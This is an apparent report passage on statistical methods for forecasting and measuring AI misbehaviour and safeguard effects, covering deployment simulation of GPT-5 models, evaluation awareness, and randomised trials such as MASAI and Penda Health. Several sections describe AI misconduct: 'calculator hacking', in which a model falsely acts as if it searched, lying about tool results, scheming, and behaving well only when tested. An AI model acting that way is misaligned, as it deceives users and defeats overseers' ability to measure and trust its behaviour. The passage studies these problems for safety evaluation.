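3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is another model that labels each reply, and calculate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
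5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates for each of the last three models from conversations with its predecessor. The data exclude business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts are therefore most reliable for the remaining traffic.

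The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

The best-known result concerns the direction of change. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues report in the appendix that these percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled across all three releases. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test set. Without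 extremism, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When changes of any size are included, the counts are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation was probably better, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 give the same median. However, a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 also has a median error factor of about 1.5, and the team's formal test showed no advantage for the simulation over this forecast.

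The simulation did better in categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than the naive forecast in 8 of those 11. These changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know in advance which categories will have them. The simulation also beat rates extrapolated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The researchers do not treat that comparison as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in it after seeing the outcomes.

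The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own earlier conversations in the simulation. Because the model and prompts were unchanged, any large difference from the real rates had to come mostly from the simulated environment. The mismatch between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest errors. If the team had removed it completely, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

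In its announcement, OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a figure that does not appear in the paper. It matches the sample size for each of the three earlier models, about 200,000 conversations. Behaviour at that rate would occur once on average in such a sample, and not at all 37% of the time. Williams and colleagues use a stricter limit of about 1 in 35,000 for finding new kinds of misbehaviour. Behaviour that common should occur about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers trust their audit to notice a new problem only if it occurs at least 10 times.

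### What replay holds fixed and what it misses

Suppose a new model attracts many programmers, whose conversations rarely include sexual requests. Its overall rate of disallowed sexual content could fall even if it handled every request just as its predecessor did. Replay gives both models the same prompts, so differences in the mix of requests don't affect the comparison.

Forecasting the real rate also requires assuming that future prompts will resemble past ones. This assumption held reasonably well between successive GPT-5 models, but Williams and colleagues warn against relying on it when a model gains a major new ability. If a developer lets its chatbot make bank payments for the first time, no past conversation will show how people use that feature or what the model does with it. New users can also bring requests that earlier users never made.

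Replay also regenerates only one reply. If the new model agrees to a borderline request that the old one refused, a user may then ask for something worse, but the simulation ends before that happens. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Later steps may matter more for agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task.

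Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat is a set of conversations that users agreed to release in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them with five newer OpenAI models. Of the resulting forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main paper's comparison of three models, the average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

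Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about a tool's results, as for the other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Public chat data can provide a rough check on a chatbot, but they are a poor basis for forecasts about agents.

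### Reweighting past cases for a new mix of tasks

If a developer knows how the mix of tasks will change, it can adjust its past data with importance weighting. Each past case gets a weight w, equal to the future share of its stratum divided by the past share. With n past cases, and y equal to 1 for a case with an incident and 0 otherwise, the estimated future rate is

Σ wᵢyᵢ / n

With a few simple strata, this gives the same answer as direct standardisation. It can also handle cases that differ in many ways at once, if a statistical model can estimate the ratio of future to past shares.

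The estimate becomes unstable when a few cases have very large weights. Suppose high-stakes actions will soon make up 30% of an agent's work. The agent causes incidents in 0.1% of routine actions and 2% of high-stakes ones, so its future incident rate will be 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%. The developer does not know these rates and has to estimate the future rate from 10,000 past actions.

| High-stakes share of past actions (hypothetical) | Weight of each high-stakes action | Equivalent number of equally weighted actions | Effect of one more high-stakes incident on the estimate |
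|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10% | 3 | 6,900 | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1% | 30 | 1,050 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 300 | 110 | 3 percentage points |

The third column is (Σw)² / Σw², a standard measure of how much information remains after weighting. In the last row, the developer has only 10 high-stakes actions. There is an 82% chance that none of them caused an incident, which would make the estimate about 0.07%. A single incident would raise it to about 3.07%. Over many such samples, the estimates would average to the correct rate of 0.67%, but no single estimate could be close to it.

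Capping the largest weights would make the estimate steadier but would also pull it towards the old mix of tasks. Collecting more high-stakes cases is better. If half of the 10,000 actions were high-stakes, the weights would be 0.6 and 1.4, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 8,600 equally weighted actions.

Williams and colleagues similarly propose estimating rare failures by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. Researchers could estimate everyday failure rates from a difficult test set in the same way if its designers recorded how much more likely each prompt was to be selected than an ordinary one, but few test sets come with that information.

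### A million actions without an incident

Weighting cannot help if the past data contain no incidents, because every weighted sum is zero. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the incident rate. If an incident has probability r in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

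Suppose an agent makes one million tool calls without an incident, and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its study of agents.

| Hypothetical tool calls | Number without an incident | 95% upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Reversible | 992,000 | 3.02 |
| Irreversible | 8,000 | 375 |

The limit for irreversible actions is 3 in 8,000, or 125 times the pooled limit. The two limits are consistent, since three incidents in a million calls would be a rate of 375 per million irreversible actions if all three came from the 8,000 irreversible ones. But the pooled limit applies only to work with the same mix of actions. If the company next gave the agent 100,000 irreversible actions, the pooled limit would imply at most 0.3 incidents, while the record would be compatible with more than 37. Lowering the limit for irreversible actions to 3 per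 million would require a million of them without an incident, which would take 125 million calls at the original mix.

Even the limit of 375 per million may be too low. If the company records only half of all incidents, the limit doubles. The rule also requires independent cases, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions may make many mistakes in one session. If the 8,000 irreversible actions came from 400 sessions, and actions within a session tended to succeed or fail together, the company would have only 400 independent trials. It could then rule out only failure rates above 3 in 400 sessions, or 0.75%.

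If the company had blocked every irreversible action, the rule would give no limit for them, and the company would have to extrapolate from reversible ones. If it assumed that irreversible actions are at most 10 times as risky, the limit would be about 30 per million. But it could not use the million calls to test the factor of 10, just as a robotaxi company cannot use its record in warm cities to test how its cars drive on snow.

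### Behaviour that changes when the test ends

All these calculations assume that a model's failure rate on a given kind of task is the same in a test as in real use. It may not be if the model responds to signs that it is in a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this change:

Evaluation Differential = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a model shows some behaviour, such as deceiving the user, on a set of tasks presented as a test. P_D is how often it does so on the same tasks presented as they would be in deployment. Because the tasks are the same, a change in the mix of tasks cannot cause a difference between P_T and P_D. Any feature of the setting that changes the model's behaviour counts, whether or not the model is aware of it.

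A test can differ from real use in both its tasks and the model's behaviour. Using the notation of the first section, with 1 for the test and 0 for real use, the gap in overall failure rates is

R₁ − R₀ = Σ p₀ₖ(r₁ₖ − r₀ₖ) + Σ (p₁ₖ − p₀ₖ)r₁ₖ

The first sum is the Evaluation Differential for the real mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the test's different mix. They can have opposite signs:

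| Hypothetical tasks | Share of test | Share of real use | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| High-stakes | 50% | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2.05% | 0.22% |

The overall failure rate in the test is nine times the rate in real use, mainly because the test has a different mix of tasks. The mix adds 1.91 percentage points to the test's rate, and the change in the model's behaviour subtracts 0.08. Reweighting the test to the real mix therefore gives 0.14%, which is 0.08 points below the real rate. For a customer who uses the model only for high-stakes tasks, the test understates the risk by a factor of three, even though its overall rate appears to exaggerate the danger.

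An average pooled across tests and deployment cannot reveal a difference between them. In the proof by Vishwarupe and colleagues, one model always shows a behaviour in tests and never in deployment, while another shows it half the time in both. Weighting the two settings equally gives both models an average of one half, although their differentials are 1 and 0. In another example, a model schemes (pursues a hidden goal covertly) in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the real rate is below 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. The 20-point figure is invented for the example, and Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure the differential in real deployment.

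The best evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to the same paper, models acted covertly more often when experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and less often when experimenters introduced such reasoning. These experiments show a causal effect but cannot show its size in real use, because a test without that reasoning still differs from deployment in many ways.

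Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

The link between recognising a test and behaving differently is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models with public weights. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers framed requests as hypothetical, but only 1 of 15 correlations between their measures of detection, behaviour and control was significant. A high detection rate therefore does not show that a safety result is wrong.

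The direction of any change in behaviour is also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The kind of test that a model suspects may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention does not prove that the model was unaware.

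### Why a realistic test still has to be safe

Evaluators can remove many of the cues that let a model recognise a test. In tests with Petri, its automated auditing tool, Anthropic reduced signs of test recognition by rewriting implausible scenarios and filtering out unrealistic ones. Deployment simulation uses real prompts instead. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

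OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions by its own employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. This second model had a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

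However, an agent in such a simulation cannot delete a customer's live database. Evaluators must keep an untrusted model from doing serious harm, but a deployed model needs some power to affect the world to be useful. AI safety researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. It is another lack of overlap, because in every test case a harmful action would do no real damage. Adding more irreversible actions to a sandbox corrects the mix of tasks but does not remove this difference.

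The shift to high-stakes tasks is most worrying for a model that behaves well only while it expects to be tested. Such a model could behave well whenever it was unsure and misbehave only when it was confident that an opportunity was real, so it wouldn't need to recognise every test. Evaluators would also struggle to measure its ability to recognise tests, because any imitation deployment they built would itself be a test.

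This argument is much weaker for misbehaviour that involves no such strategy. Calculator hacking occurred in ordinary conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release. The later error in forecasting its rate came mainly from technical differences in the simulated environment. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations measured something close to an Evaluation Differential, and the large gap for calculator hacking did not depend on the model recognising a test.

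Another objection is that present models have limited abilities. Evaluators could ask skilled people, assisted by language models, to distinguish a test from a real deployment. If these people failed, a model of similar ability would probably fail too. That would be useful evidence, but people might overlook a signal that a model uses, such as a date later than those in any test. A model might also have learned to distinguish tests from real use through simple habits, without deliberate reasoning.

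A developer can also raise the stakes gradually after release and measure incidents at each level. A good record with refunds of up to $100 would be evidence about small payments from actual use rather than an artificial test. Applying that record to transfers of $1 million would still require an assumption, since a model waiting for a valuable opportunity would have had no reason to misbehave over $100.

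## Assigning safety measures so that their effect can be measured

Most of the corrections so far apply to comparisons in which someone assigned safeguards for reasons other than measurement, such as saving effort or responding to incidents. A company that is about to introduce a safeguard can avoid much of the selection bias by assigning it in a way that lets its effect be measured.

Random assignment removes confounding because whether a task is guarded does not depend on its difficulty. In the formula from the first section, the second term depends on p₁ₖ − p₀ₖ, the gap between each stratum's share of guarded work and its share of unguarded work. Under random assignment this gap is zero on average for every stratum, including those nobody recorded. If the hypothetical company had tossed a coin for each of its 200,000 tasks, each group would have received about 60,000 easy tasks and 40,000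 hard ones, and both would have had about 4.6 incidents per 1,000. The confidence interval accounts for the small imbalance that chance would leave. Randomisation does not correct for outcomes that go missing later, such as incidents in lost logs.

### Choosing what to randomise

The company could randomise by request, user or site. Smaller units give more independent cases, but they work only if guarding one case doesn't affect the others. Suppose a classifier blocks each harmful request with a probability of 80%, and blocked users rephrase and try again, up to five attempts in all. Randomising requests would show 80% fewer harmful answers per harmful request. Randomising users would show that the classifier stopped only 33% (0.8⁵) of the users seeking harmful answers, because the rest got through within five attempts.

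| Unit | Spillover it captures | Spillover that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | None | A blocked user tries again |
| User | Retries and learning by the same user | Colleagues share accounts or advice |
| Clinician or other operator | Lessons from one case applied to the next | Colleagues copy each other |
| Site | Shared habits and equipment | Staff or patients move between sites |

Larger units make the result less precise, because cases within a unit tend to resemble each other. If each unit contributes m cases and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same unit, N cases give the same precision as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a hypothetical ρ of 0.01, 10,000 patients split evenly among 100 clinicians are equivalent to about 5,000 independent patients, and the same patients split evenly among 10 clinics are equivalent to about 900.

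*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give people access to AI. It recommends choosing the unit of assignment based on how participants affect one another, monitoring whether participants follow their assignment, and keeping the same model version throughout.

### Comparing people as assigned

Some people assigned a safeguard will turn it off. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone by assignment, whatever they did afterwards. With Z equal to 1 for people assigned the safeguard and 0 for the others, and Y for the outcome, it is

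E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Suppose half of a company's users are careful and have 2 incidents per 100 users a month, while the careless half have 6. Only the careful ones leave an assigned safeguard on. If the safeguard is useless, the group assigned it and the control group both average 4, so the intention-to-treat effect is correctly zero. Comparing only the users who left it on with the whole control group would give 2 against 4, a false reduction of 50%.

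If the safeguard instead halves incidents among those who use it, the assigned group averages 3.5 incidents. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering the safeguard, is then −0.5, a reduction of 12.5%. Dividing −0.5 by 0.5, the share of assigned users who left the safeguard on, gives −1, the effect on those users. This division works if nobody in the control group has the safeguard and if being assigned it changes nothing for people who turn it off.

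### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious findings and determined how many radiologists would read each exam. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk exam, and two read each high-risk exam.

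*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial tested non-inferiority, which meant ruling out an increase above a set margin of 20%, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish a decrease, because the rates represent only about 82 and 93 cancers.

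*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

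PRAIM, the observational German study, estimated a 17.6% increase in detection after weighting, compared with 29% in MASAI. PRAIM kept two radiologists for every exam and let them choose whether to use AI, whereas in MASAI the AI determined how many radiologists read the exam. The two programmes also used different software, so the gap between the estimates can't be treated as the bias left in PRAIM. The gap could also be chance, since PRAIM's interval extends to 30.8%. MASAI's interim estimate, based on the first 80,033 women, was an increase of about 20%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. A direct test of bias would have to randomise some exams under PRAIM's protocol and compare the result with an observational analysis of other exams under the same protocol.

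### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, built AI Consult on an OpenAI model. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Two studies have tested the tool by randomising clinicians.

The first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which visits had used it rated a sample of 5,666 and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in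 the analysis.

The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured what happened to patients. It randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The randomisation was by clinician because one person could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failure.

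The raw odds ratio is 1.08, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the estimate even though the trial was randomised. The likely reason is that the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the control patients, and another supplied 2% and 13%. Each group had only about 50 clinicians, who saw different numbers of patients, so chance could produce large imbalances that would not arise if thousands of patients were randomised individually.

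Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Both problems would make the groups more alike and reduce the measured benefit. Agweyu and colleagues, like Korom and colleagues before them, excluded patients seen by clinicians from both groups. This departs slightly from strict intention-to-treat analysis, because handovers happen after assignment and may be more common in complicated cases.

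### Tasks that never enter the trial

Randomisation protects only the comparison between cases that enter a trial. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described how this limit caused problems in its study of programmers' productivity. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

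When surveyed, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that took 2 hours with AI but would take 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part. The tasks likely to benefit most from AI were therefore missing from both groups of the trial, and METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit. Ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were an estimated 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

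Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Withholding tasks before assignment leaves the comparison valid for the tasks that remain, but dropping them afterwards makes the two arms unlike each other, which can bias the comparison.

A safety trial could lose its most important tasks in the same way. Suppose a safeguard halves incidents on high-stakes tasks, from 10 to 5 per 1,000 tasks, and has no effect on routine tasks, which cause 1 per 1,000. High-stakes tasks make up 10% of the work, so using the safeguard everywhere would cut incidents from 1.9 to 1.4 per 1,000, or 26%. If staff kept 80% of the high-stakes tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without the safeguard, the trial would show a reduction of only 9%.

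METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. It could also randomly assign each developer to a single condition, but warns that this would discourage even more of them from taking part. A company can often avoid the problem by automatically assigning each task, as it arrives, to receive the safeguard or not. If staff must be able to opt out, the company should record the tasks they keep back, so that it knows which kinds of task the result leaves out.

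### How many cases a rare incident requires

Write p₀ for the incident rate without the safeguard and p₁ for the rate with it. For rare incidents, the number of cases needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to two-sided significance at 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a safeguard that halves a rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives about 4.7 million cases per arm.

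| Incident rate without the safeguard | Cases per arm to detect a 50% reduction | Cases per arm to detect a 25% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 22 million |

Every trial in the middle column would have, on average, about 47 incidents in one arm and 24 in the other, because precision depends on the number of incidents, not the number of uneventful cases. If the company recorded only half of its incidents, it would need twice as many cases. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter threshold for novel claims, a p-value below 0.005, which would raise the 4.7 million cases to about 8 million. A popular chatbot could supply that many conversations, but a group of clinics could not. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes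 such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

A common alternative is to count near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If dangerous events, whether or not they end in harm, are 100 times as common as harm, a trial that counts them needs about a hundredth as many cases. But the rate of harm is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the share that end in harm, and a safeguard can change either factor.

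| Hypothetical safeguard | Dangerous events per million actions | Share ending in harm | Harmful incidents per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Prevents only minor mistakes | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Catches harm at the last moment | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

A count of dangerous events would show a 60% improvement from the second safeguard and none from the third, although only the third prevents harm. Near-misses are therefore most useful when the safeguard acts early and there is separate evidence that it does not change how often the remaining dangerous events end in harm.

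The clinicians' errors at Penda are a similar substitute for harm to patients. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that, by the raters' standard, about 55% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error. In the later trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients, so most such errors probably do not lead to failure within 14 days. The raters also worked from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes can lower the error count without changing the care. But the later trial was too small to show that errors are a bad substitute. Detecting the same 13% fall in treatment failures, from 2.0% to 1.74%, would have taken about 43,000 patients per arm even without clustering, about nine times as many as the trial had.

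### When everyone needs the safeguard

A company may consider it unacceptable to deny some users a safeguard indefinitely. If it must introduce the safeguard in stages anyway, it can randomise the order in which teams receive it. In this staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the safeguard, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison.

The comparison has to be between teams in the same month, because other things change over time. In the next example, a useless safeguard is introduced while model updates reduce incidents for every team.

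| Month (hypothetical) | Incidents per 1,000 tasks, all teams | Teams with the safeguard | Teams waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None | A, B, C |
| 2 | 9 | A | B, C |
| 3 | 6 | A, B | C |
| 4 | 5 | A, B, C | None |

If the teams do equal amounts of work, pooling all months gives 9 incidents per 1,000 without the safeguard and 6 with it, an apparent cut of a third. But within months 2 and 3, guarded and waiting teams have the same rate. Months 1 and 4 contain no comparison between the two groups, so a company that rushes the rollout loses most of the evidence.

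Controlling for calendar time can also hide a real effect if nearly everyone changes at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The average number of code changes each developer submitted rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers write that their estimators attributed the steep rise in early 2026 to calendar time rather than AI, which understated AI's effect. The effect of a safety measure that reaches all teams within a few weeks would be hard to measure for the same reason.

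Another option is silent running, in which a new safeguard records what it would have done but does not act, while the existing safeguards stay on. Since the new safeguard blocks nothing, the company can see the outcome of every action it would have blocked. Suppose it would have stopped 2,000 of a million actions, including 40 of the 50 that caused incidents. It would then have prevented at most 80% of incidents and blocked 1,960 actions unnecessarily.

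The true benefit could be much smaller, because running a measure silently cannot show how people or agents respond to a block. Penda ran AI Consult silently for its control group, so Korom and colleagues could compare the rate at which visits in each group ended with a red signal unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the signals. Penda judged the red signals to be generally good, so the clinicians were often ignoring sound advice. Coaching and feedback then lowered the rate substantially. Clinicians in the AI group also learned to avoid setting off red signals, and the share of their visits with any red signal fell from 45% to 35%. Once they had learned this, comparing only the flagged visits in the two groups would no longer be fair.

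### Cases just above and below a threshold

Many safeguards act when a risk score passes a threshold. If a score of 0.70 triggers human approval, an action scoring 0.701 is probably much like one scoring 0.699. Comparing actions just above and just below the threshold can therefore show the effect of approval without withholding it from any action the rule covers. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

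Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, apply it to models that pass some cases to a person. Let K be a case's score, κ the threshold at or above which a person decides, and T equal to 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The effect of deferral at the threshold is

τ = lim (k → κ from above) E[T | K = k] − lim (k → κ from below) E[T | K = k]

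To estimate the effect, an analyst fits one line to the cases just below the threshold and another to those just above, giving the nearest cases the most weight. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at the threshold. For a safeguard, the outcome T can record incidents instead of correct decisions.

Comparing average incident rates on each side of the threshold would be misleading because risk usually rises with the score. Suppose the incident rate for unapproved actions rises steadily from 2 per 1,000 at a score of 0.60 to 4 at the threshold of 0.70. With approval, the rate rises steadily from 1.5 at the threshold to 2.5 at a score of 0.80. At the threshold, approval therefore lowers the rate by 2.5 per 1,000. If actions are spread evenly over these scores, the averages are 3 and 2, which suggests a reduction of only 1.

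The method assumes that outcomes would vary smoothly across the threshold if the decision-maker did not change there. Palomba and colleagues note that this assumption fails if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. It also fails if users learn the rule and split a large payment into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, or if the company records incidents more carefully above it. The result applies only to borderline cases, while the safeguard may matter most for actions far above the threshold.

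Silent running can remove that last limit for deferral. If the model also answers the deferred cases without anybody acting on its answers, the average effect of deferral on those cases is the person's accuracy minus the model's. Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real data sets. On a hate speech data set, when the best-performing method passed 10% of cases to people, they were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the model on those cases, which raised the whole system's accuracy by about 3 points. On a galaxy classification data set, people were less accurate than the model on the deferred cases when the model deferred more than about 30% of all cases.

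Most of the threshold estimates on the real data sets were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small and few cases lie near any threshold. The design is therefore better suited to a safeguard that scores millions of actions.

### Comparing changes over time

If the company has already chosen who gets the safeguard, it can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the guarded group with the change in another group over the same period:

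(guarded after − guarded before) − (unguarded after − unguarded before)

Suppose incidents in guarded teams fall from 8 to 5 per 1,000 tasks, while in unguarded teams they fall from 4 to 3. The estimated effect of the safeguard is −3 − (−1) = −2 per 1,000. Subtracting one change from the other cancels out any lasting difference in difficulty between the groups, but the method assumes that without the safeguard incidents in both groups would have changed by the same amount. If they would have changed by the same percentage, incidents in the guarded teams would have fallen to 6 anyway, and the safeguard prevented only 1 per 1,000. Data from several earlier months can help show which assumption is more plausible.

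Regression to the mean breaks the assumption. In the earlier example of 400 teams that each average 4 incidents a month, the company gave a useless safeguard to the 20 or so that had averaged 8.7 in one unlucky month. The other 380 must have averaged about 3.75 that month. The next month, both groups average 4. The estimate is (4 − 8.7) − (4 − 3.75), or about 5 fewer incidents per team. A simple before-and-after comparison would show 4.7 fewer, so subtracting the other teams' change makes the error slightly larger.

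The company could avoid this error by leaving out the period that influenced its choice of teams, as it could in a before-and-after comparison. It could also give the safeguard to 10 of the 20 teams, chosen at random, and to the other 10 a month later. Both groups would be expected to fall to 4 incidents in the first month, so comparing them would correctly show no effect.

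## Testing for selection that was not measured

Most published safety figures come from non-randomised comparisons. An analyst cannot reassign the safeguard afterwards, but can still look for signs of selection. The data contain no evidence about unmeasured factors, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) points out, so the available checks can only expose selection or show how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion.

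### Checks on the recorded factors

An analyst can first compare the mix of work in the two groups. The comparison has to use exposure, such as tasks or miles, because the mix of incidents also depends on risk. In the IIHS data, 3% of Waymo's crashes and 5% of human drivers' crashes happened on wet roads. As with darkness, Teoh and colleagues lacked the mileage needed to turn these shares into rates. Even if both groups drove the same share of their miles on wet roads, one might have driven in heavier rain.

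The next step is to compare incident rates within each stratum. The freeway benchmarks from Scanlon and colleagues make this possible for road type. Strata can also be time periods. Waymo's crash rate was 57% below the human rate in 2023 and 71% below it in 2024, but those figures are based on 16 and 47 Waymo crashes, so the change could be due to chance. Similar ratios in every stratum suggest that the recorded factor does not explain the result, but a hidden factor could still affect every stratum in the same way.

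The analyst also needs to find strata without overlap, and incidents are again a poor guide. Waymo's lack of crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph could mean that it avoided those roads or that it drove on them without crashing. A careless definition can also remove overlap. In the federal crash file, Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that keeping only the "none" entries from 2021 to 2024 left 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's, which is almost no data for comparing companies. Overlap is necessary for a fair comparison, but guarded and unguarded cases in the same stratum can still differ in difficulty.

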